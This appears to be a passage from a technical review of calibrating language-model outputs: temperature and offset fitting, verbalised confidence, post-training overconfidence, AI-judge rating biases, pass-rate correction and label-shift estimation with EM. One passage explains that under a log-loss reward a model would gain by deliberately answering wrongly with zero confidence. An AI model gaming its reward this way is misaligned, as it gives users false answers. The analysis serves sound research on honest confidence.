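Fitting a temperature to every prompt avoids this problem but leaves very little data for each fit. Dhar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash five, six or eight random examples per prompt. The fitted temperatures lowered its average ECE from 0.122 to 0.082 but raised its Brier score from 0.246 to 0.261. Qwen3.5-9B's ECE also fell, from 0.102 to 0.073, while its Brier score rose from 0.308 to 0.321.

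A temperature estimated from so few cases will be too high for some prompts and too low for others. These errors can partly cancel within an ECE bin, but each one adds to the Brier score. CalibFormer lowered both ECE and the Brier score on both models, probably because it learned from thousands of earlier prompts how much weight to give a handful of examples.

### Balanced answers and better answers

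Zhao, Sakai and Inoue (2024), in *NoisyICL*, report improvements in both senses of calibration from one unusual change. They add random noise to the model's parameters θ before giving it the prompt:

$$\theta' = (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.02^2)$$

The strength λ ranged from 0.002 to 0.2. It was chosen separately for each model and dataset using labelled validation cases, so the method needs labels. The tests covered 12 datasets and two old models, with four examples in each prompt.

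| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with noise | ECE, original | ECE, with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.259 | 0.204 |
| GPT-2 (137 million parameters) | 44.4% | 49.1% | 0.236 | 0.187 |

The experiments measured bias separately, by leaving the input empty and checking how evenly the model spread its probability over the labels. In most cases the spread became more even. Noise that flattens the outputs would explain both results. Flatter outputs favour any one answer less strongly, and they are also less confident, which is appropriate for models that are wrong about half the time.

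However, four of the 12 datasets account for nearly all of GPT-J's average gain in accuracy. On one of them, a hate speech dataset, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.2% while macro-F1, which counts every class equally, fell from 26.6 to 24.2. The noisy model was apparently giving the most common answer more often. That raises accuracy on imbalanced data, but it's hard to call it removing a bias. An even spread across the classes on an empty input didn't guarantee that the model would treat them evenly on real inputs.

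*TriCalRAG*, which separates the balance of the answers from confidence calibration, also shows why a single accuracy measure isn't enough. On its evenly split system logs, a program that always reported a fault would have 50% precision and 100% recall, giving an F1 score of 0.667. The two main models averaged lower F1 scores, 0.644 and 0.560.

Adding similar past incidents to the prompt improved accuracy as well as balance. It raised F1 on all four datasets for both extra models tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude's overall score rose from 0.566 to 0.695, but this result comes from a single run. The estimated cost per 1,000 incidents rose from $0.94 to $2.15.

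## What can be corrected when a model gives only words or ratings?

The corrections above use the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, but many chat models show users only text. Even when the probabilities are available, they can mislead. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing and has usually reached an answer before it states the final one, so the tokens of that final answer are almost certain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) read confidence from those tokens in a model with 7 billion parameters and got an ECE of 0.36 on questions about Wikipedia passages. The same probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time, so the ranking was useful and the error was mostly in the scale.

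A user who sees only text can ask the model how confident it is, and researchers call the answer verbalised confidence. The user can also ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back.

### Asking for a number, or asking again

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models released up to early 2026 for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The 200 multiple-choice questions included precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly have seen, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. The models scored between 0.103 and 0.367, and five of them did worse than guessing.

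One person, with internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the two best models. But the Brier score also improves with accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored 0.143, and its actual confidences improved that to 0.103. The person got about 70% right, so a constant confidence of 70% would have scored 0.21. The person's confidences therefore added much more information than the model's.

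If a model gives its confidence as a number, a user with labelled cases can correct it like any other score, for example with Platt scaling. The user can also correct phrases such as "fairly sure" by replacing each one with the share of answers that were right when the model used it, which is histogram binning with one bin per phrase. But neither method can distinguish between answers that received the same number or phrase. If a model gives 95% every time and is right 70% of the time, the best correction is to replace every 95% with 70%.

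Repeated sampling has different errors:

- With ten samples, an answer that the model gives 70% of the time has a standard error of 14 percentage points.
- A model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100% confidence for it.
- The result depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of zero, the samples are all practically identical, so every answer looks certain.
- Someone has to decide which differently worded answers count as the same.

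The share of matching samples is therefore another raw score, which needs its own correction against known answers.

### What post-training does to confidence

Developers turn a text predictor into a chat assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations and human preferences. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report was an early source for the finding that this step damages calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites the report for that finding and separates the effect of post-training from the effect of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns.

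They tested six open models on MMLU exam questions, using the probabilities of all four options.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
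| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the training added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat format another 0.027. The larger model in each family suffered less.

Asking for a percentage didn't avoid the problem. The researchers asked each model about all four options in turn, and the tuned models' stated percentages had an ECE between 0.41 and 0.71. This test is harsh because three of the four options are wrong, so a model that gave every option 90% would have an ECE of 0.65.

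The models were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's. The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average in the model's turn, and confidence in words, converted to numbers, was 27 points higher. This resembles an offset towards "correct", because it raises confidence in wrong answers too. A user can avoid it by pasting the answer into their own message and asking how likely it is to be right. Moving the answer this way lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 on average, but by only 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B.

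A model may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind its stated confidence (the cosine between their directions was below 0.04, where 0 means no alignment). Steering the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal reduced calibration error substantially, but this requires access to the model's internals.

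### Training that rewards honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence:

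$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected penalty is smallest at q = p, where it equals p(1−p). The expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with p, so the model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Log loss is also a proper score, but it fails here. With log loss, the expected reward at q = p would be

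$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Whenever its answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model would earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

With the Brier reward, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.03 on the Wikipedia questions, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training, so the benefit only partly carried over.

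Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found one reason for this. Before such training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning only rewards numbers that the model actually produces. If the model states confidence value i with probability π_i, the push on that value's score is

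$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where u_i is the expected reward for stating it and J is the average reward. A value that the model states once in a thousand answers therefore gets almost no push, however well it would pay. After training with the Brier reward, Qwen3-8B was 39.1 points less accurate on one maths test than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is the average of the question's success rate and that answer's correctness (1 or 0). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average target is still 40%. The training set contains equally many answers at each target level, so the model is trained on low numbers as well as high ones. With this stage, ECE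 after reinforcement learning was 0.086 instead of 0.145 on maths and 0.182 instead of 0.312 on other tasks. An ECE of 0.182 is still large enough that users should check the stated confidences on their own questions.

### Forecasts that lean and forecasts that hedge

Forecasts can have two separate kinds of error. They may lean towards one outcome, which an offset can correct, or stay too close to 50%, which a slope above 1 can correct.

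People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, but language models have no common tendency of this kind. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, analysed responses to 37,975 question variations. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models in Braun's study leaned towards "No" in English. In that benchmark's tests, some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

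*OptimismBench* (2026) measured bias towards good outcomes in 16 models. Fourteen were too optimistic, with scores from +4.2 to +16.6 on a scale where 0 means no bias. The other two, both from Anthropic, were too pessimistic, at −5.1 and −7.7. When the scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the bias disappeared, so giving a model the base rate may be the simplest correction.

An optimistic model overestimates the chance of good outcomes, which is different from leaning towards "yes". Its forecast is too high for "Will the patient recover?" and too low for "Will the company go bankrupt?". Lowering the forecast for every question would correct the first and make the second worse.

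Before the outcome is known, a user can check whether a model leans towards "yes" by asking it for the probability of an event and of its opposite. If it answers 60% and 55%, the total is 15 points too high, which suggests that each forecast is about 7.5 points too high. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search such pairs of questions in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. The squared error was 0.047. If this is the average squared distance of the pairs' sums from 1, the typical gap was about 22 points. Averaging ten times as many runs reduced the squared error to 0.011.

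Averaging ten times as many runs should cut the random part of the squared error to a tenth and leave the part due to constant bias unchanged, so the two figures imply a random part of about 0.040 and a constant part of about 0.007. The square root of 0.007 is about 0.085, or about 4 points per forecast, so any constant bias towards "yes" was small. Most of the inconsistency was noise, which an offset can't remove.

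Hedging is a different problem, which can be corrected by moving forecasts away from 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur et al., 2025) averaged ten forecasts per question and then multiplied the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. On one set of questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The fixed value did nearly as well as one fitted to the other questions in the set (0.1071) and better than one fitted to a different benchmark (0.1104). However, the correction worsens forecasts on the wrong side of 50%. If an event that later happens gets 45%, the correction lowers it to 41%.

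A year later, Yuan and colleagues, a group that partly overlaps with the earlier one, applied the same slope to their GPT-5.1 forecaster, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They didn't test why. The forecasts may already have been far enough from 50%, or too many may have been on the wrong side of it.

Some models are overconfident and need their forecasts made less extreme. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 prediction-market questions and found them overconfident, with ECEs between 0.120 and 0.395. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst ECE. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat a constant forecast of the 40% base rate, and only slightly. A slope of √3 would make these overconfident forecasts even more extreme, so a forecaster's slope should come from its own record on resolved questions.

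Yuan and colleagues improved their forecaster much more with a second model that read the reasoning behind several related forecasts and revised them together. This lowered the Brier score to 0.1375, compared with 0.1476 when the second model saw only the questions and the numerical forecasts. Much of the gain apparently came from evidence in the reasoning, which a curve fitted to the probabilities does not use.

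### Judges that favour a place, a length or a number

An AI judge is a language model that rates answers or picks the better of two. If it favours the answer shown first, the user can run every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. For a single pair, the user can accept the verdict if the judge picks the same answer both times and otherwise call it a tie.

Correcting a judge's preference for long answers requires human verdicts on some of the pairs it judged, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't change which one is longer. If the judge favours the longer answer more often than people do, the user can fit an offset that grows with the difference in length and subtract it. Without the human verdicts, the user can't tell a bias from a sensible preference for more complete answers.

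Model judges often overuse certain ratings. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, had four older open models rate translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9. After post-training, the ratings clustered around 8, regardless of quality. The tuned models still agreed with human ratings better than the base models did in most cases, so reverting to the base model was not a solution.

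They tried reshaping the ratings to match the distribution of human ones. The judge rates each text ten times, and each rating y gets the weight

$$w(y) \propto \frac{\text{share of human ratings equal to } y}{\text{share of the judge's ratings equal to } y}$$

Suppose a model judge rates a text ten times, giving eight 8s and two 6s. If it uses 8 three times as often as people do and 6 half as often, each 8 gets a weight of 1/3 and each 6 a weight of 2. The average falls from 7.6 to 6.8. Giving the 6s more weight helps only if they carry information about the text. If they are random slips, it amplifies noise. If all ten ratings are 8, weighting doesn't change the average.

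The table shows correlations with human ratings. Its "new scale" columns use 1–100 for translation and 1–5 for grammar.

| Judge | Translation, 0–9 | Translation, reshaped | Translation, new scale | Grammar, 0–9 | Grammar, reshaped | Grammar, new scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
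| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Sato and colleagues conclude that reshaping slightly helped the more accurate judges and hurt the weaker ones. The translation results fit this, although the change for two judges was tiny. The grammar results are mixed. The weakest judge, Llama, lost nearly all its agreement with people, but Mistral improved and the fairly accurate Qwen got slightly worse.

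They recommend changing the rating scale instead, which worked better for the weaker judges. But the best scale differed between tasks and models, so a user needs some human ratings to choose one.

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correction can be too strong. It studied models used as stand-ins for survey respondents rather than as judges. Given a description of a person, the models tended to choose kinder and more socially approved answers than real people did. Li and colleagues corrected this with contextual calibration at an adjustable strength. They took the baseline from the model's answers when it responded as an unspecified "survey respondent". For Qwen3-32B, a strength of about 0.5 brought all six kinds of question close to the human results. At full strength, the correction overshot on several of them,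 making the model's answers less kind than people's.

Suppose the model gives the kinder of two answers 70% for the person described and 80% for the unspecified respondent. Full correction lowers the 70% to 37%, and half correction lowers it to 54%. If 55% of such people choose the kinder answer, full correction has removed a preference that these people actually have.

Changing the sampling temperature moved GPT-4.1-mini's average lean by no more than 0.01, as expected of a shift. The correction needs answer probabilities, so it doesn't work directly on a model that gives only words. A user could estimate both sets of probabilities by asking each question many times, but this would cost much more.

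### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes a user needs only a total, such as the share of a model's answers that are acceptable. A judge's errors distort this total in a predictable way. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share π of the answers is good, the judge passes

$$\text{observed} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

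Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity passes 60% of the answers. The corrected estimate of the share of good answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 45 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones, which makes 60. The formula corrects the overall rate, but we can't use it to find which 15 of the 60 passes are wrong.

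The correction also changes comparisons between models. If the same judge passes 60% of one model's answers and 66% of another's, the corrected estimates are 50% and 60%, so the estimated gap is 10 points instead of 6. Random error grows by the same factor, so an uncertainty of 3 points in the observed rate becomes 5 points in the estimate. If the judge is more lenient with one model's style, each model needs its own error rates.

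False alarms matter most when the thing being counted is rare. Alur and colleagues used an AI judge to flag search results that revealed the outcome of a question their forecaster had to predict. They then checked 502 cases by hand.

| | Outcome really given away | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

The judge flagged 16% of these cases, but only 5% gave away the outcome. Its sensitivity was 64%. Its specificity was 86%, so it would flag about 14% of cases even if none gave away the outcome. If it flagged only 10% of a new batch, the formula would give −7%. The user should treat the true share as close to zero, or check by hand whether the judge's error rates are different on the new batch.

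## Which correction comes first, and what if the mix of cases changes?

The choice between bias correction and confidence calibration depends on what the user does with the output, and many systems need both. Bias correction is enough for a user who only needs the best answer, if all answers are about equally common. A user who acts on a probability needs confidence calibration, for example to pass every case below 90% to a person.

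| Use | Correction | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick an answer when all answers are about equally common | Bias correction | None for a neutral input or for averaging over option orders; unlabelled cases for a batch average |
| Act on a probability | Slope and offset | Labelled cases from the population of use |
| Act on probabilities from several prompts or questions | Bias correction, then slope and offset | Labelled cases, plus unlabelled ones if the bias estimate uses a batch |
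| Rank the cases of one yes-no question, for example to review the riskiest 50 | Neither | None |
| Keep using a calibrated model after the base rates change | Base-rate replacement | The new base rates, or unlabelled new cases |

Ranking the cases of one yes-no question needs no correction, because adding an offset and multiplying by a positive slope don't change their order. A user without labelled cases can still remove a response bias, but can't check whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

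### Why the order matters

A user who needs both corrections should work in this order:

1. Average over the option orders.
2. Remove the response bias that remains.
3. Fit a slope and an offset on labelled cases from the population of use.
4. Check the result on labelled cases that played no part in the fit.

Averaging comes first because an option may be at the top of one list and at the bottom of the next. The advantage it gets from its position then differs between cases, so no fixed offset can remove it. Zhang and colleagues average the uncorrected scores for a second reason. They estimate the response bias separately for each option order, and dividing it out before averaging would add an extra term to the scores that cancels only if the bias depends on position alone.

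The response bias has to be removed before fitting a temperature, because a temperature fitted to biased scores partly compensates for the bias. In the balanced clinic from earlier, the model whose log-odds are all 1.099 too high gives 90% with the symptom and 50% without it, instead of 75% and 25%. An offset alone would correct this, but the fitted temperature is 2, because that turns the 90% into 75% and leaves the 50% unchanged. Removing the bias afterwards gives 63% and 37%, so the model is underconfident. Removing the bias first gives the correct 75% and 25%, and the fitted temperature is then 1.

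The offset also has to be on the right scale. Suppose a neutral input gets a raw log-odds of c, and the model needs a temperature of T. For a case with a raw log-odds of x, the corrected value is

$$\frac{x - c}{T} = \frac{x}{T} - \frac{c}{T}$$

A user who divides the scores by T first must therefore subtract c/T, not c. Suppose the neutral input scores 80% (log-odds 1.386), T is 2, and a case scores 94% (log-odds 2.773). The correct result is (2.773 − 1.386)/2 = 0.693, or 67%. Dividing the case's score by 2 and then subtracting the full 1.386 gives 0, or 50%. The same mistake would put the neutral input at 33% instead of 50%, so the model would be biased in the opposite direction.

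Fitting the slope and offset together on labelled cases avoids the problem, because the fit finds whatever offset suits the slope. It also absorbs any constant offset that the user subtracted beforehand:

$$a(x - c) + b = ax + (b - ac)$$

With a single yes-no prompt and enough labelled cases, removing the response bias before calibration doesn't change the final probabilities, because the offset fitted during calibration corrects the same bias. Removing it first does matter when one fit covers several prompts. If one prompt raises the log-odds by 1 and another lowers them by 1, no single offset can correct both. It also matters for anyone who fits only a temperature, as Zhang and colleagues did, because a temperature rescales the log-odds but can't shift them.

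The second step removes a preference that came from the prompt and the model's training text, and the third can add one based on how often each label occurs in the labelled cases. If 10% of those cases are positive, the fitted offset makes the model favour "negative" again on a neutral input.

The last step follows the metrologists' rule that an adjusted instrument needs recalibration. Any change to an earlier step changes the scores that the slope and offset act on. For example, when Zhang and colleagues fitted their temperature, they re-estimated the response bias from the labelled cases alone. Accuracy differed by up to 1.3 points from the version without the temperature. A temperature alone can't change accuracy, so the difference came from the new bias estimate.

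### Replacing one base rate with another

A model can lose its calibration even if the model itself doesn't change. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank that sorts customer messages. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage it is four in ten. If complaints and other messages each still read as they did before, this is label shift, in which the base rates change but the cases within each class look the same as before.

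Under label shift, the evidence term in Bayes' rule stays the same and only the base-rate term changes. The correction subtracts the old base rate's log-odds and adds the new one's:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}} + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}}$$

Here π is the base rate. For the bank, the correction multiplies the odds of "complaint" by 6, so a 30% probability becomes 72%. With more than two answers, the user multiplies each answer's probability by its new base rate, divides by its old base rate, and rescales the results so they add up to one.

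Temperature scaling has to come before the correction for a new base rate, because that correction needs a calibrated probability. Suppose a calibrated model gives a case 80% where the base rate is 50%. The odds are 4 to 1. At a base rate of 10%, they become 4 to 9, or 31%. An overconfident model that doubles its log-odds would have given the same case 16 to 1, or 94%. The base-rate correction turns this into 16 to 9, or 64%, more than twice the correct probability. Applying a temperature of 2 afterwards, which halves the log-odds, only lowers it to 57%.

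A response bias measured on the model's raw scores must be divided by T before it is applied to the calibrated log-odds, but a base-rate offset comes from case counts, so it applies in full.

Medical researchers often face this problem when they move a model to another hospital. One model predicts large coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model for predicting medium-to-giant coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease* reports that these aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou. The researchers attributed the model's miscalibration to this difference and refitted only the intercept. If nothing else differed, the formula above gives a shift of about 1.5 in log-odds.

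Whether label shift is a fair assumption depends on the task. Alexandari and colleagues argue that it suits diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak makes a disease more common without changing the symptoms it produces. The assumption suits the bank less well, because complaints about an outage may be worded differently from ordinary complaints.

### Estimating the new base rates without labels

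Often nobody knows the new base rates. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate them from a batch of new, unlabelled cases. Their method is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure that alternates between guessing missing information, here the true answers, and re-estimating the quantities that depend on it, here the base rates.

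1. Start with the old base rates as the estimate.
2. Convert every case's probabilities from the old base rates to the current estimate, using the step described above.
3. Average the converted probabilities over the batch. The averages are the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops moving.

In symbols, for answer i, case x_k and round s:

$$p_i^{(s)}(x_k) = \frac{p_i(x_k)\,\pi_i^{(s)}/\pi_i^{\text{old}}}{\sum_j p_j(x_k)\,\pi_j^{(s)}/\pi_j^{\text{old}}}, \qquad \pi_i^{(s+1)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_i^{(s)}(x_k)$$

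Suppose the clinic's model was trained on balanced data and correctly gives a 75% chance of illness with the symptom and 25% without it. It is then used on 1,000 new patients, of whom 300 have the symptom. The average prediction is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25% = 40%. This is too high, because the predictions are still based on half the patients being ill. Converting them to a base rate of 40% gives 67% and 18%, which average 33%. Repeating the conversion with a base rate of 33% gives an average of 28%. The tenth estimate is 14.6%, and the estimates eventually settle at 10%.

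The result is the base rate that best fits the batch. According to the model, the symptom occurs in 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones. If a share π of patients is ill, the share with the symptom should be 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π). Setting this equal to the observed 30% gives π = 10%.

In the same calculation, an overconfident model that gives a 90% probability of illness to patients with the symptom and 10% to those without it implies that the symptom occurs in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The equation is then 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.3, so the estimated base rate is 25%. Patients with the symptom then get a 75% probability of illness instead of the correct 25%.

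Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum, a solution better only than those near it. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that any local maximum is also the global one, because the procedure maximises a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the base rates, which is concave. An ordinary optimiser can therefore replace the rounds, which helps when they converge as slowly as they did in the clinic.

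### How well the estimate works

Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on data where the classes were equally common and tested them on data where some classes were more common than others. The first row of the table uses artificial data, and the other three use medical records. The last column shows the accuracy with the true base rates, which a user wouldn't normally know.

| Test data | True base rate | Estimated | Accuracy, unadjusted | Accuracy, estimated base rates | Accuracy, true base rates |
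| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial (Ringnorm) | 10% | 14.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The gains are real, but on the diabetes and liver data, the adjusted networks still did worse than always giving the more common answer, which would have been right 80% of the time. Correct probabilities, once adjusted, would have done at least that well, so the networks' probabilities must have been off. This isn't surprising, since each network had learned from only 100 patients.

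On the artificial data, they also compared EM with an older method that counts how often the classifier confuses one class with another and solves for the base rates. When there are only two possible answers, this is the Rogan-Gladen estimate used above to correct a judge's pass rate. The true base rate was 20%, and across training and test sets of various sizes, EM overestimated it by 3.3 points on average and the older method by 6.6. Shrinking the test set from 1,000 cases to 100 had little effect.

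A user can also test whether the base rates have changed at all. The test compares how well the new and old base rates explain the batch:

$$G = 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln \sum_i \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}}\, p_i(x_k)$$

With two possible answers, G would exceed about 6.6 only 1% of the time if nothing had changed. For the clinic's 1,000 patients, G is 165. On the artificial data, the test detected the change in all ten runs at each of eight changed base rates, and gave no false alarms in the ten runs without a change. Adjusting anyway in those ten runs lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The test uses the same probabilities as the estimate, so a miscalibrated model can cause a false alarm.

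### Why the estimate needs class offsets

Alexandari and colleagues tested which kind of calibration works best before this procedure. They used the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. They calibrated each model on held-out cases, resampled the test set to change its class shares, and then ran EM without using the test labels.

In the retinal data, 73% of the photographs showed healthy retinas. The table shows the results with 1,500 calibration cases. The first two measures come from data without a shift, and the last two columns show the median accuracy gain from adapting, over 100 runs.

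| Calibration before EM | Log loss | ECE | Gain, 50% healthy | Gain, 90% healthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.638 | 0.087 | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| One temperature | 0.568 | 0.039 | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |
| One slope per class, no offsets | 0.539 | 0.020 | 4.2 points | 2.5 points |
| One temperature, one offset per class | 0.509 | 0.021 | 4.6 points | 3.7 points |
| One slope and one offset per class | 0.509 | 0.020 | 4.6 points | 3.7 points |

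Temperature scaling helped only a little. It leaves a gap between average predictions and class shares, and EM uses that gap as evidence about the base rates. The methods with offsets largely close the gap, and they gave the largest gains here.

The last three rows have almost the same ECE, but their gains differ. Log loss predicted the gains better, so a user who plans to adapt a model should compare calibration methods by log loss.

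The base-rate estimates improved more than the accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the most extreme shifts and 8,000 cases, EM's median squared error in the estimated ratio of new to old base rates was 0.0080 without calibration, 0.0069 with a temperature and 0.0002 with class offsets added. The best method based on counting confusions had an error of 0.0009. It did better than EM on uncalibrated models, so it's a reasonable fallback for them. But on CIFAR-100, a temperature alone improved accuracy nearly as much as adding offsets did, or slightly more.

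The choice of old base rates to enter into EM turned out to matter far more. The two natural options are the share of each class among the labelled cases and the model's average prediction for each class on those cases. If the two differ and the user enters the class shares, EM will estimate a shift even in data where nothing has changed. Alexandari and colleagues proved that, with enough data, only the average prediction prevents this.

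On the retinal data, using the class shares as the old base rate after temperature scaling lowered accuracy by 65 points when half the photographs were healthy and by 92 points when 90% were. Using the average predictions instead raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.1 points, respectively. The suggested explanation is that the correction divides by the old base rate, so a small error in a rare class's share can greatly change the ratio. After calibration with class offsets, both choices gave the same result because the fitted offsets make the average predictions equal the class shares.

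More recent work builds on these methods. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes EM and the confusion-based methods as the state of the art, and stresses that EM needs a fully calibrated and reasonably accurate model. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) offers a version for cases that arrive one at a time.

### The same steps with prompted models

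A prompted language model has no training data for the task, so it has no obvious old base rate. In its place, Iqbal and colleagues used the model's average prediction on unlabelled cases from before the shift. They tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for options supplied by the caller, and on several open models. They also tested DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained on each task's labels. The table shows the average ECE over 200 simulated shifts.

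| Model and task | Uncorrected | EM, no labels | Temperature | Temperature and class offsets, then EM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev, financial sentiment | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.038 |
| Nimble-9B, financial sentiment | 0.271 | 0.243 | 0.132 | 0.035 |
| DeBERTa, financial sentiment | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| Jev, hate speech | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Jev, question types | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.037 |

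EM without labels helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the labelled cases. These models were badly calibrated before any shift, and a change in the base rate added little to the average error. When a model was already well calibrated, the full procedure sometimes made its calibration slightly worse. On one set of requests to a digital assistant, it raised Nimble-9B's ECE from 0.011 to 0.017.

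Two shortcuts made the results worse. Starting EM from the true class shares instead of Jev's average predictions raised its ECE on financial sentiment to 0.172, a problem that Alexandari and colleagues had already found. Contextual calibration raised it to 0.472. On the financial and hate speech tasks, contextual calibration also lowered the macro-F1 of all the prompted models, by 7.6 to 27.0 points. Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and it gave the right answer a probability of exactly 0% in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the task. The correction multiplies probabilities by a ratio of base rates, so it can't raise a probability of zero.

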